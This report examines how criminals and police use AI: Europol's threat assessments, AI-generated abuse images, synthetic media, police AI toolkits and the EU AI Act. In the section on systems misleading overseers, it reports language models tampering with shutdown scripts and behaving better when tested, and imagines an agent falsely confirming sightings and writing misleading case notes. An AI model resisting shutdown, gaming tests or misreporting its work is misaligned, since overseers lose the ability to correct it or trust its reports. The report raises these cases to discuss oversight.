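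Europol sums up its concern as a "velocity gap", the growing difference in speed between offenders and police. It doesn't define the gap more exactly or measure it, but its account of fake websites illustrates the idea. Fraudsters register a web address that resembles a bank's and use it until the authorities get it blocked, which can take a long time because reporting is not automatic and requests to other countries go through slow judicial channels. If a fake site catches 50 people a day and the authorities need ten days to block it, it will have 500 victims. If AI lets the same gang run four such sites in four languages, those ten days will produce 2,000 victims, even though the police are working as fast as before.

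Europol recommends that police adopt AI and work more closely with technology companies, and it also calls for longer data retention and lawful access to evidence. In this example, however, the delay comes from procedure, so faster cooperation between countries would reduce the number of victims whether or not the police used AI.

The best argument for Europol's view is that AI reduces the labour and skill that crime requires. A large international fraud used to need people who wrote well in the victims' languages, people to make phone calls and a programmer. AI can now do part of each job cheaply. If the size of a gang's workforce used to limit how many people it could cheat, cheaper labour will mean more fraud, even if the methods are old. The case of the Tokyo man who wrote malicious software with chatbots, without technical training, shows that the skill barrier has fallen in at least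 some cases.

Before they had chatbots, criminals who lacked technical skills could already buy or rent them, along with the tools they needed, through what is known as crime-as-a-service. The best-known seller of ransomware, which locks or steals a victim's data and demands payment, was LockBit. Its core team wrote the software and ran the website, and the customers who carried out the attacks kept on average three-quarters of each ransom. Police disrupted the group in 2024, but it released a new version in September 2025 for a little over 400 euros. Phobos, a similar service, let customers run attacks with minimal technical expertise. Someone with a few hundred euros could therefore start carrying out ransomware attacks without any help from AI.

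Fraud also depends on physical equipment. A fraudster who can write a perfect message with AI still needs phone numbers and accounts to send it from. The IOCTA attributes most online fraud operations to "SIM farms", racks of devices that each hold hundreds of mobile phone cards and send messages or open accounts under false numbers. Seven Latvians arrested in October 2025 had at least 1,200 of these devices and 40,000 cards, and their customers had used the service to create more than 49 million online accounts. Europol describes all of these causes, but its evidence doesn't show how much of the growth in fraud each one explains.

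### How Europol reaches its judgements

Europol bases the SOCTA on information from the investigations it supports and on questionnaires about criminal networks and types of crime, which it sends to EU member states and partner countries. It supplements these with published research, official statistics and similar material. In 2025, companies on Europol's advisory groups contributed for the first time.

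Analysts assess this material against a long list of indicators. Some are descriptive and help explain a crime, while others are threat indicators, which also count towards its ranking. The ranking combines the current threat, its impact and its expected evolution. "Innovation and new technologies" is a descriptive indicator, so the spread of AI does not by itself move a crime up the ranking. AI can affect the ranking through threat indicators, such as the sophistication of a network's tools, and through the forecast of how the crime will evolve. Member states may comment on the draft and propose changes. Europol publishes the list of indicators but no scores or weights, so outsiders cannot recalculate the ranking.

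The IOCTA has a simpler evidence base. According to its appendix, the core is criminal intelligence from major investigations that Europol's cybercrime centre supported in 2025. The centre's specialists add their own knowledge, and analysts consult internal and external reports. The material is mostly qualitative, and Europol describes the result as a "law enforcement centric view".

Europol has access to seized servers, suspects and victims' reports that no outside researcher could match. But its cases are only those that police noticed and that were large or international enough to reach Europol, which limits what it can conclude about AI. Its assessments may understate criminal use of AI if gangs that use it well escape attention, or overstate it if cases involving AI draw more interest because the technology is new. Investigators also often cannot tell whether AI was used, since a fluent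 phishing email looks the same whether a person or a program wrote it.

None of the many figures in Europol's IOCTA measures how often criminals used AI. The figures include more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025 and a rise of about 70 per cent in American reports of financial sexual extortion of children in the first half of that year. The passage on criminal language models cites a single source, a report by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Europol credits "industry intelligence" for the finding that fraudsters use public models.

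AI also features less in the two assessments' cases than in their general statements. Each of the SOCTA's three chapters on online crime describes one case. The first is the action against LockBit, and the second is JuicyFields, a bogus investment scheme in cannabis plants that cost its victims about 645 million euros. Neither involved AI in Europol's account. The IOCTA describes operations against a drug market, a currency laundering service, the Latvian SIM farm, ransomware groups and a pro-Russian hacking network, also without mentioning AI. The exception in both assessments is a Danish case of AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

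Seven academics who advised on the SOCTA wrote a short comment at the end of it. They praised Europol's openness to research and the assessment's value to policymakers. They also wanted it to include more peer-reviewed research and established theory, and called clear and consistent definitions essential. Europol uses "AI" for both a chatbot that corrects a fraudster's grammar and software that runs a large cyber-attack, and a clearer definition would separate the two.

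### Abuse images made with AI

AI's contribution to AI-generated CSAM is certain, because the images would not exist without it. Europol distinguishes fully synthetic material, which software generates entirely and which shows no actual event, from partially synthetic material, which starts from an existing picture. That picture may be an ordinary photograph of a real child or adult. Offenders often run the software offline, away from any company's filters, with models trained on images of real abuse. Even fully synthetic images can therefore derive from crimes against real children.

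An investigation that began in Denmark established AI-generated child sexual abuse material as an international policing problem. A Danish man made the images with AI and distributed them through a website, where users paid a token sum for a password. He advertised on social media with innocuous AI-made pictures of children. About 1,500 members joined a community that exchanged tips on making the material and avoiding detection, and customers came from 29 countries. Danish police arrested him in November 2024.

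Operation Cumberland then targeted the customers. Denmark's National Special Crime Unit led it, according to the Council of Europe's *Denmark, Bosnia and Herzegovina and others*. Police in several countries made most of the arrests simultaneously on 26 February 2025. The Record's *Global crackdown on AI-generated child sexual abuse material leads to 25 arrests* lists 273 suspects, 33 house searches and 173 seized devices by that point. A Danish tip also led to charges against two alleged subscribers in Australia, according to Jacobs (2025) in *Operation Cumberland*. Police in Banja Luka, Bosnia and Herzegovina, made an arrest using information from Europol. The BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse* reports that Europol found the case "exceptionally challenging" because many countries had no law against such images.

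Generated images of abuse harm police work mainly through their volume. When officers find an abuse image, they usually compare its digital fingerprint with those in a database of known images. If it is new, a child may be in danger at that moment, so specialists search the picture for clues such as a school uniform, a wall socket or a product on a shelf. A newly generated image matches nothing in the database, so it appears to show a new victim. Analysts may spend hours searching for a child who doesn't exist, or dismiss a photograph of a real child as a fake. Partially synthetic images cause a further problem because they may combine the face of a real child in one place with the abuse of another child years earlier.

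Europol made the same point when it announced the arrests, warning that identifying offenders and victims becomes steadily harder as the volume of material grows (LBC, *25 arrested as part of global crackdown on AI-generated child sex abuse*). It also holds that fully artificial images contribute to the sexualisation of children even when they depict no real victim, as Riehle (2025) reports in *Hit against AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

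Volume is one of the few aspects of AI and crime that anyone has counted. The Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,440 AI-generated child sexual abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. The count covers only videos its analysts found and confirmed, but better searching alone probably doesn't explain such a large rise.

The Danish site was still small compared with the trade in recordings of real abuse. Kidflix, a dark web streaming service that police closed in 2025, had 1.8 million registered users and about 80,000 videos. Investigators identified about 1,400 suspects and protected 39 children. Time that specialists spend on artificial images is taken from cases like Kidflix, which makes the problem urgent even though most of the material still shows real children.

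### Three national views

Britain's National Crime Agency takes much the same view as Europol. The agency's *National Strategic Assessment 2026* (2026), based on intelligence from January to December 2025, covers nine threats, including fraud, cybercrime, drugs and child sexual abuse. The agency treats AI as a means of committing these crimes, so it does not list AI as a separate threat. In another account of its work, it groups AI tools with online platforms and encrypted communication as things that help criminals find victims and buy in skills.

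Its head, Graeme Biggar, went further when he introduced the assessment, arguing in a speech that technology was no longer simply a tool for criminals and was "reshaping crime itself" (Professional Security, 2026). Yet the threats his agency judged to have grown in 2025 were drugs, organised immigration crime and illicit finance. The list did not include fraud, cybercrime or child sexual abuse, the crimes for which Europol makes its strongest claims about AI. These may have stayed level at an already high point, or the agency may not measure them finely enough to detect a rise. Either way, its findings for the year do not show an increase in the crimes that AI should affect most.

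Biggar thought change was fastest in cybercrime. His examples from the previous 18 months, quoted by Computer Weekly, included attacks on Transport for London, Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Jaguar Land Rover. Europol blames the attack on Transport for London, and the extortion of many British retailers, on the group Scattered Spider. It describes the members as mostly English-speaking hackers who got into company networks by deceiving people, and does not mention AI. Fluent English and a confident telephone manner were enough, and AI can now supply both to criminals who lack them.

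In the United States, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) collects reports from victims through its Internet Crime Complaint Center. It received 859,532 in 2024, with losses of 16.6 billion dollars. Victims seldom know whether AI wrote a message or produced a voice, so the complaints are a poor guide to how often criminals use it. In a public warning in December 2024, the FBI said that generative AI saves criminals time and effort and removes errors that might give them away. It advised families to agree on a secret word to check that a relative on the telephone is genuine. This is a simple form of situational crime prevention, since it works against a cloned voice even if nobody can tell that the voice is cloned.

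The FBI had an easier legal position than the European forces in Operation Cumberland because American federal law already covered realistic AI-made abuse images. It reminded the public of this in March 2024, citing a child psychiatrist in North Carolina who was sentenced to 40 years for sexually exploiting a minor and using AI to make such images.

The Australian Centre to Counter Child Exploitation, which the Australian Federal Police leads, handled the Danish tip as it would any other report of abuse material, and the two men faced ordinary possession charges. A 2025 review by the Australian Institute of Criminology found that nearly all studies of AI and child sexual abuse concerned software for detecting abuse material, and hardly any examined how offenders use AI. Police therefore know more about this crime than academics do, and there are few independent studies to check the assessments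 against.

### Interpol on synthetic media

Interpol's main concern in *Beyond Illusions* (2024), a background paper for police, was the effect of synthetic media on evidence. The paper defines synthetic media as images, video, audio or text wholly or partly generated or altered with AI. This is wider than "deepfake", which Interpol uses for realistic depictions of people in situations that never happened. The paper came out of an expert group that had been studying virtual worlds, and companies that sell detection software supplied some of its illustrations.

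In its opening pages Interpol repeated Europol's 2022 forecast that 90 per cent of online content could be synthetic by 2026, but moved the date forward to 2025, citing a Hollywood trade magazine's report from a technology fair. By 2026 Interpol was more cautious. In *Project SynthWave PLUS*, its description of a current project, it expects only "a significant proportion" of online information to be AI-generated in the coming years.

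The paper is stronger on how synthetic media affects investigations. A suspect could present an invented video as an alibi, or a forged recording could implicate an innocent person. Interpol also shares Europol's earlier worry that suspects will dismiss genuine recordings as fakes, which it calls the "liar's dividend". A suspect can do this without using AI, as long as the jury knows such fakes exist.

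Identity checks are also at risk. Banks often ask new customers to blink, smile or turn their heads on camera to show that a live person is present. Fraudsters can make these movements themselves while software replaces their face in real time. If they pass, they can open accounts in another person's name and use them to launder money. In the terms of the 2020 joint report, this is both a use and an abuse of AI.

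Interpol recommends combining several checks to identify fakes: tracing where a file came from, reading its metadata on creation and editing, searching the internet for an original and looking for oddities of language. Each can fail, and messaging apps often strip out the metadata. Detection software helps, but Interpol warns that it is not adequate on its own and that experienced examiners must interpret its results. Many police forces have few such examiners, which would make it hard for them to settle whether a suspected file is fake.

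Interpol has since moved from background papers to regional work, with Japanese funding. It launched Project SynthWave in March 2025, and the follow-up project runs from March 2026 to February 2027. Interpol's *Forged Realities*, a study that came out of this work, describes how police in South-East Asia apply existing laws to crimes involving synthetic media.

*Beyond Illusions* also recommends the technology to police, and discusses these uses before the threats. Officers could use it to change an undercover colleague's appearance with invented scars or tattoos, build realistic training exercises or reconstruct a crime scene for a public appeal. They could also turn a witness's description into a picture of the suspect, which Interpol expects to be accurate and detailed. When it proposes this method, Interpol does not mention that witnesses usually remember only a few features, so the software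 has to invent the rest of the face.

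## AI in police hands as the risk to be governed

If software invents the parts of a face that a witness can't remember, police may look for the wrong person, even if no criminal misuses the software. Police have already made such mistakes with face recognition. In January 2020, Detroit officers arrested Robert Williams in front of his family because a program had matched his driving licence photograph to poor footage of a shoplifter. They held him for about 30 hours over a theft he didn't commit.

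Interpol and UNICRI have worked on the harms of police AI since 2018, alongside their work on criminals. They want police to adopt more AI, but they believe it needs rules because it can injure people and damage public trust.

### From a first meeting to a toolkit

About 50 law enforcement participants from 13 countries attended UNICRI and Interpol's first joint meeting in Singapore in July 2018, TahawulTech reported. UNICRI's *Tackling future policing challenges with AI and robotics* (2018) records that the organisers described AI as a threat in the hands of criminals and an opportunity for police. In their March 2019 report on the meeting, UNICRI and Interpol asked that police AI be fair, accountable, transparent and explainable. "Explainable" means a person can understand why a system reached its result.

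Police conduct then became a greater concern. The organisers titled their second meeting, in July 2019, "Understanding the potential and promoting accountability" (UNICRI, 2019). In their second report, *Towards Responsible AI Innovation*, published in May 2020, Interpol and UNICRI warned that police use of AI raised "very real and serious human rights concerns".

Interpol and UNICRI spent 2021 drafting practical guidance. According to Interpol (2022), a core group met online three times, first to choose example uses and then to work out how the old principles of policing fit the new ones for AI. The two bodies also held a consultation on human rights. They launched the Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement in 2023 and issued a revised version in March 2024 (Interpol's *Revised toolkit empowers law enforcement with responsible AI practices*, 2024). The toolkit has seven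 documents and a user guide. Its use is voluntary, and UNICRI says national authorities "retain full autonomy over their AI journey".

By the fifth meeting, in Curitiba, Brazil, in August 2025, attendance had grown to more than 200 experts from 42 countries. The theme was "Advancing Public Safety with AI", and the sessions covered police applications, criminal uses and preparation for the future. In Interpol's *Innovation Snapshots* (2025), Secretary General Valdecy Urquiza asks each participant for one concrete commitment, such as a joint pilot project or a partnership with a company or university. UNICRI's *5th Global Meeting on Artificial Intelligence for Law Enforcement* (2025) lists practical applications first on the agenda and "policy considerations" further down. The emphasis had moved from accountability towards adoption, though a meeting's title and agenda are only a rough guide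 to what people discussed.

The toolkit's next phase, an EU-funded project called AI-POL, began at the same event with a first workshop for police leaders. It is meant to help forces in Brazil, India, Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Oman adopt AI responsibly (EU Global Threats programme's *Opening Ceremony at the 5th Global Meeting on AI for Law Enforcement*, 2026).

### Five principles

*Principles for Responsible AI Innovation* (2024) is the foundation of Interpol and UNICRI's AI toolkit for police. Its five core principles are lawfulness, minimisation of harm, human autonomy, fairness and good governance. Fifteen narrower principles under these set out what police should do.

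Lawfulness comes first because it limits everything else. Police need a legal basis and a legitimate aim before they interfere with anyone's rights, and the interference must be necessary and proportionate. Interpol and UNICRI illustrate this with a program that scans devices seized in child abuse investigations. It would expose the messages of the suspect, the victims and everyone else who had written to the suspect. A police force should not buy the program unless the law gives a clear basis for this intrusion, and officers must stop scanning once the case closes.

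For Interpol and UNICRI, minimising harm covers accuracy, security, effects on people's well-being, and cost. They avoided the phrase "do no harm" because they accept that police can sometimes justify harm. They also warn forces against buying AI merely because others have it.

Respect for human autonomy requires that officers keep control and that the public knows which systems police use. Interpol and UNICRI's guidance is strictest on this principle, and it generally advises against systems that make decisions about the real world and act on them without human supervision.

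Fairness requires police to check for discrimination and give people a way to challenge a decision and obtain redress. For example, software that answers emergency calls must quickly pass a call to a person if it cannot understand the caller's accent. Good governance consists largely of keeping records. For each result, a force should be able to find the input, the model and its settings, the output, the date and the name of the officer who used it.

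These principles can conflict. Police are supposed to understand how a system reaches its conclusions, but Interpol and UNICRI concede that only deep learning, which is very hard to interpret, is accurate enough for real use on images and speech. When police cannot fully satisfy one principle, they propose relying more on other safeguards, such as better testing.

### Scoring a force's readiness

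Senior staff use Interpol and UNICRI's *Organizational Readiness Assessment Questionnaire* (2024) to judge whether their force is ready to adopt AI. They score 57 statements from 0 ("untrue" or "don't know") to 4 ("very true"). Of these, 18 cover the force's culture, 21 its staff and expertise, and 18 its procedures. One statement is that the force is prepared to halt, recalibrate or decommission a system that causes harm. At least two people should complete the exercise separately, and the lower result counts.

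A force's points in each part determine which of five levels it is on. For example, a force with 35 of the 72 points for culture is at level 3.

A force's level partly reflects how much AI it uses. Interpol and UNICRI describe forces at level 4 as having moved on to complex tasks such as surveillance and face recognition, and forces at level 5 as using AI in many of their core functions. A force that studied face recognition carefully and decided against it could score well on most of the questionnaire's statements but would not match the description of the top levels. One of the statements is that AI "may not always be the right approach", so the questionnaire's writers did see this possibility.

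### Scoring the risk: a missing girl

The team in charge of a particular system uses Interpol and UNICRI's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2024). It has 24 paired questions, each on something that could go wrong. The team scores the likelihood from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely) and the impact on people from 1 (insignificant) to 5 (catastrophic), and then multiplies:

risk = likelihood × impact

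A result of 1 to 3 is low, 4 to 6 medium, 8 to 12 high and 15 to 25 extreme. The team does not add up the 24 results, so a good score on one question cannot offset a bad one on another.

Suppose a 14-year-old girl has disappeared, and a police force considers loading her photograph into live face recognition cameras at the city's railway stations. The program estimates the likelihood that each passing face is hers and raises an alert above a chosen threshold. If 20,000 people pass in a day and the program wrongly flags one in 1,000, officers will get 20 false alerts. Raising the threshold so that it wrongly flags only one in 10,000 would cut this to two, but the program would then be more likely to miss the girl if her head were turned. Interpol and UNICRI note that some systems are more than 99 per cent accurate in ideal conditions but fall below 80 per cent on poor images.

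A cautious team might pay particular attention to four of the 24 questions. The table gives plausible scores for the live search and for a narrower plan, in which officers search only footage recorded at two stations in the hours after she was last seen. Under the narrower plan, the force first tests the program on similar images of people from all the city's ethnic groups, and an officer compares every match with the photograph before anyone acts.

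| Risk | Live search | Recorded footage |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong matches harm people | 4 × 3 = 12, high | 2 × 2 = 4, medium |
| The search invades passers-by's privacy | 5 × 3 = 15, extreme | 3 × 2 = 6, medium |
| Poor training data leads to unequal treatment | 3 × 4 = 12, high | 1 × 4 = 4, medium |
| Environmental cost | 2 × 1 = 2, low | 2 × 1 = 2, low |

The live search poses an extreme privacy risk because it scans thousands of people who have no connection with the case. Interpol and UNICRI call for urgent action on extreme risks, which can include redesigning or discontinuing the system. Here the redesign replaces the live search with the recorded search, which reduces every risk to medium or low.

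Interpol and UNICRI advise forces to accept only low risks and to reduce any that are medium, high or extreme. But a risk with an impact of 4 always scores at least 4, which is medium, however unlikely it is. In the table, unequal treatment gets an impact of 4 because officers might scale back other searches when the program finds nothing, and a girl from a group it recognises badly could then come to serious harm. Testing can make that very unlikely, but the risk would still be medium. Most police uses of AI carry some risk of severe harm, such as a wrongful arrest, so a force that followed the rule literally would have to give up nearly all of them. In practice, forces will probably treat the rule as an aim or persuade themselves that the impact is only moderate.

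Small differences of judgement can also change the rating. A risk scored 2 × 3 is medium, but a team that thinks it slightly more likely would score it 3 × 3, which is high. The people who score the system also run the project.

The questionnaire covers only the harm a system might do, so managers must weigh its benefits, such as finding the girl, separately, using Interpol and UNICRI's *Responsible AI Innovation in Action Workbook* (2024). In the workbook, the project team records whether each principle is sufficiently fulfilled, preferably with the help of colleagues who did not answer the earlier questions, and a manager ticks "proceed", "do not proceed" or a list of improvements. The workbook also advises that if a system turns out not to work, the force should end the project, whatever it has already spent.

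### Has it changed a decision?

There is little evidence that the toolkit has changed what police forces do. Northeastern University, where the philosopher Cansu Canca helped to develop it, reports that police agencies around the world now use it for training, and that it first has them consider whether they need AI at all. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-POL* (2025) lists greater awareness of the toolkit and strategies based on readiness assessments among the results. Those are steps towards changing decisions, but neither is a case of a force redesigning or dropping a system because of its score. Forces rarely publish their completed assessments, so such a decision could easily go unreported.

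The effects of lawsuits are clearer. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The judges also found that the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that officers may no longer arrest anyone based on a face recognition result alone. Both forces changed their rules on points the toolkit covers because they had been sued.

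### Accountability to outsiders

Europol has approached the problem through outside scrutiny. Its partner in the project Accountability Principles for Artificial Intelligence (AP4AI) is CENTRIC, a security research centre at Sheffield Hallam University, and several EU agencies, including the Agency for Fundamental Rights, have supported the work. *Sheffield Hallam University*, the British government's summary of the project, lists twelve principles, eight of which concern the police force itself. The force's use of AI must be lawful, transparent, explainable and professional, and all of it must be open to scrutiny. The force must also keep sound evidence, learn from its mistakes and deal constructively with its critics.

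Much of that repeats the Interpol toolkit. The other four principles are more distinctive because they concern the people who check the police. Independence means overseers must not answer to the force they oversee. Compellability means they can require the force to hand over information, and enforceability means their findings have consequences. Pluralism means involving everyone with a stake, including the communities that police watch. A force that followed these principles in the missing-girl case would submit its scores to somebody who could reject them.

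CENTRIC and Europol produced a self-assessment tool that a police force can use to draw up an "accountability agreement" showing how it meets the AP4AI principles. AP4AI does not create overseers, so whether anyone can act on that agreement depends on national law.

Sheffield Hallam University reports that more than 6,000 people in 30 countries took part in the project's public consultation. Most supported police use of AI to protect children and find criminals, and about nine in ten expected the police to be held accountable for how they used it. CENTRIC's *Citizen Consultation on the Police Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeated the exercise with 10,114 people in Britain between April and June 2025. Most again favoured police use, with the least support for automating emergency calls. Biometric Update's *UK citizens say the police should be using AI* reports that three-quarters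 wanted compulsory accountability procedures before police used AI, and fewer than a fifth thought there was already enough accountability. Voluntary toolkits do not meet that demand for compulsory procedures.

UNICRI's smaller survey collected 670 responses from six continents between November 2022 and June 2023, too few to describe opinion in any one country. *Not Just Another Tool* (2024) reports that respondents were cautiously optimistic about police AI, especially in investigations of serious crime, but worried about privacy, discrimination and decisions made in real time. People who trusted their police were more likely to accept police AI. Those with the most reason to distrust the police, such as minorities whom officers stop more often, may be the least willing to accept it and the most exposed to its errors.

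Respondents also repeatedly complained that they did not know how their local police used AI. UNICRI's *Decoding Transparency* (2026), which draws on interviews with 52 specialists, addresses that complaint. It advises police to publish which systems they use, for what purposes and under what rules, to admit mistakes, and to write transparency clauses into contracts with suppliers. It also advises them to spread "positive, truthful narratives" about AI and public safety, which mixes informing the public with persuading it. Civil society groups such as Digital Rights Watch regard openness as a duty police owe whether or not it wins support (Thorpe, *Transparency is not a luxury in police AI, it is the absolute minimum*, 2026).

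### Europol's guide on bias

In 2025 Europol's Innovation Lab published a practical guide to AI bias in law enforcement. The guide describes how bias can enter a system through its data, its design and the way officers use it. The Lab recommends that forces test systems for bias before deployment and regularly afterwards, document the results and train their staff.

Testing for bias requires choosing what to measure, and reasonable measures can give different results. For example, a program might predict who will reoffend in two groups of 100 people, where 50 people in group A and 20 in group B will in fact reoffend. If the program catches 80 per cent of future reoffenders in each group, and 80 per cent of the people it flags in each group reoffend, it treats the groups equally by those two measures.

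In group A, the program flags 50 people, including 10 of the 50 who would not have reoffended, an error rate of 20 per cent. In group B, it flags 20 people, including four of the 80 who would not have reoffended, an error rate of 5 per cent. Someone who would not have reoffended is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Unless a program is perfect, it cannot equalise all three measures when the groups reoffend at different rates. The recorded rates are also doubtful, because police records show only the people officers caught, and officers may have watched group A more closely. Better data can reduce bias, but a police force must still decide which kind of unfairness matters most, and the public should have a say in that decision as well as technicians.

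### Rules that bind the police

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, replaces some of this advice with law. Since February 2025, it has barred police in the EU from using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. They may still use AI to support a human assessment that rests on objective facts about a person's involvement in crime.

The Act also prohibits police from using live face recognition in public places, except to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, the member state must have passed a law allowing it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, officers can begin at once and apply for approval within 24 hours. A live search for the missing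 girl could therefore be lawful in some EU countries, even though it scored "extreme" for privacy in the example.

The Act classes most other sensitive police uses of AI as "high-risk", including lie detectors, tools that assess evidence and programs that estimate who may offend. Developers of these systems must manage the risks, use suitable data, build in automatic logs and make sure a person can oversee and stop the system. Police forces that use them have duties of their own. Constantino, in *Accountable AI*, argues that accountability requires obligations on both developers and police, because an officer cannot properly supervise a system that its developer has explained badly.

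The EU AI Act also exempts police from some of its rules. They enter their systems in a part of the EU register that the public cannot see. The Act generally requires two people to confirm a face recognition match, but a country can waive this for police if it considers the requirement disproportionate. In urgent cases, police can start using a high-risk system before its official checks are complete, provided they apply for authorisation straight away. The Act does not cover systems used only for national security.

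The high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment in force since that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including the police ones, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Data protection law and the Act's prohibitions already apply, but a police force can buy an evidence-assessment program in 2026 without the testing and logging that the Act will eventually require.

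Britain governs police use of AI mainly through policy. In 2023 the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the country's forces, agreed a covenant that police use of AI should be lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust. The covenant is not legally binding. In January 2026 the chief constable of West Midlands Police admitted to Members of Parliament that a false claim in his force's case for banning Israeli football fans from a match had come from Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. The claim referred to a fixture that never took place, and officers had not checked it. The government has since set up PoliceAI, a national centre that began work in April 2026, and says forces should assess algorithms before deployment and define who is accountable for the output (Digital Watch's *UK to launch national centre for AI in policing*, 2026).

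### Systems that might mislead their overseers

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, also ask developers for human oversight, thorough testing, records of what a system did, and a reliable way to stop it. Interpol and UNICRI go further than many developers by telling users to consider doing without AI and advising against highly autonomous systems.

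The two groups differ in what they assume about the system itself. Interpol and UNICRI ask developers whether a human operator can give a stop command safely and in time. That is the right question for face recognition, which cannot prevent anyone from switching it off, but it is insufficient for an AI agent. In 2025 the American group Palisade Research found that some language models tampered with a shutdown script to finish their tasks.

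A face recognition program makes the same errors whether or not it is being tested, so results from a good test should carry over to similar conditions in use. But some language models can detect when they are being tested, and they may behave better then than in ordinary use.

Records have a similar weakness. A log of inputs and outputs is enough to reconstruct a face match. But if a force gave an AI agent its whole missing-person caseload and rewarded it for closing cases, the agent might mark doubtful sightings as confirmed, much as the boat-racing program circled the lagoon for points. If the agent also wrote the case notes, a supervisor reading them would see only successful cases, and would have to check with the families to find the problem.

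Interpol and UNICRI ask developers how they will ensure that a system "does not manipulate or deceive individuals". Their risk questionnaire gives the example of features that work on users' subconscious, which a designer has built in. The question on weak human control similarly lists discrimination, excessive surveillance and lost trust, all of which can follow when people supervise an ordinary program badly.

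The scoring system could still cover a loss of control, since Interpol and UNICRI say a catastrophic impact may include "existential threats to society or the environment". A team that judged such an event very unlikely would score it 1 × 5 = 5, a medium risk, the same as a slight inconvenience that was almost certain to happen. Only the rule against accepting any risk above low would prevent the force from going ahead.

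## The case that police framing serves police interests

Police bodies get budgets, staff and legal powers by persuading governments that a threat is serious and that policing can reduce it. They therefore have a stake in how governments understand AI. In 2003 the criminologist James Sheptycki argued that police agencies present organised crime as a law enforcement problem, which makes more law enforcement look like the answer. Civil liberties groups now make a similar charge about AI. The charge can be true even if everyone at Europol and Interpol is honest, because people may focus on the dangers they know how to fight and recommend the remedies their organisation would supply.

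Europol is the best test of whether police framing serves police interests. It asks for new powers in the same documents that describe the threat, and EU lawmakers are now deciding how far to extend its mandate.

### What Europol asks for

In the foreword to the 2026 IOCTA, Catherine De Bolle, then Europol's executive director, began with criminals' use of AI before turning to encryption and data retention. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so the company carrying it has nothing readable to give the police. Data retention rules determine how long phone and internet companies keep records, such as who used an internet address and when. A reader could easily conclude that AI had made her requests on both issues urgent, but the report's chapters mostly give other reasons.

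| What Europol wants | Its main evidence | AI's part in that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger and more uniform data retention | Criminals rent servers through chains of firms in several countries, so records arrive late or incomplete | None |
| Access to encrypted messages | Offenders groom children and trade abuse images in encrypted group chats | Slight: some groups contain bots that alter images |
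| AI tools for police | Fraudsters reach victims faster, and generated abuse images overload analysts | Central |
| Stricter identity checks on SIM cards | SIM farms depend on buying cards in bulk | None |

The requests on encryption and data retention also long predate generative AI, and Europol would clearly still want both powers if criminals stopped using AI. In April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the law that had required phone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications. In 2015 Rob Wainwright, then Europol's director, called encrypted communication the biggest problem for authorities dealing with terrorism. In 2019 Europol and Eurojust, the EU agency for prosecutors, listed loss of data first among the obstacles in cybercrime cases, citing both encryption and the lack of retention laws.

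Given this history, Europol can't have exaggerated AI to invent these requests, but it has attached them to a new threat that does little to support them. Lawmakers should judge the requests on the evidence about encryption and hosting. They should also ask how police would get access, because Europol and the EU's cybersecurity agency jointly warned in 2016 that deliberately weakening encryption would also weaken protection against criminals. The IOCTA calls for new rules and cooperation with online services without explaining how to avoid that problem.

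Only the request for AI tools follows from the findings on AI. The case for these tools is stronger for sorting thousands of generated images than for removing fake websites, which stay online because procedures are slow.

Critics do have evidence of another link between AI and data. Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data*, an investigation based on internal documents, quotes the minutes of a 2022 meeting between Europol and a senior European Commission official. Europol's position was that "all data is useful and should be passed to law enforcement", and that it needed good data to train algorithms. The Commission had just proposed scanning people's devices for child sexual abuse material, and Europol suggested that the technology could look for other content as well. On this reasoning, police need AI because criminals use it, and they need more people's data to train it. A finding about fraudsters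 then becomes a case for collecting data on people who have done nothing wrong.

On 24 June 2026 the Commission proposed a new law to govern Europol and a budget of €3 billion, about double the current one. The civil liberties group Statewatch reports in *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) that the Commission justifies the change partly by the need to keep pace with technology. Under the proposal, Europol could take in data on people with no link to an investigation and decide afterwards whether it was relevant. It could also bid for EU research money to develop police technology, which current law forbids. EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, had objected a year earlier that the Commission was evaluating Europol's existing mandate while already preparing a new one, so the evaluation could only serve to support the expansion. The European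 Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2026), an internal quality review, rated the impact assessment "positive with reservations".

### A method outsiders cannot check

Criminologists were criticising Europol's assessments long before AI featured in them. In *The incantations of the EU organised crime policy making*, Petrus van Duyne and Tom Vander Beken (2009) found that the Organised Crime Threat Assessment, the predecessor of the SOCTA, relied largely on data that member states chose to disclose, used a defective definition of organised crime and had no "counting unit" from which to work out a threat.

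If one country reported a fraud ring of 50 people as a single group and its neighbour reported a similar ring as five groups of ten, Europol would have six groups on file and no sound way of telling which country had the bigger problem, or whether either problem had grown. Van Duyne and Vander Beken also found little in the public versions of the assessments that a reader could not learn from open sources. EU governments claimed to base their decisions on the assessments, but the two researchers thought the process looked "more like a ritual incantation".

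Europol has since improved its method. It replaced the old assessment with the SOCTA in 2013, publishes its list of indicators and invites academics to comment. But the objection about counting still holds for AI. A usable unit would be easy to devise, for example a fraud investigation in which officers found AI tools on a seized computer, but Europol has published no such count. The objection about open sources holds in part. Europol's account of criminal language models relies on a security company's public report, but its account of the Latvian SIM farm draws on an investigation it supported.

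Europol has good reason to keep details of live cases secret, since they could warn suspects. But the scores and weights behind its ranking of crimes would identify nobody, and publishing them would let outsiders see whether a small change of judgement would reorder the list.

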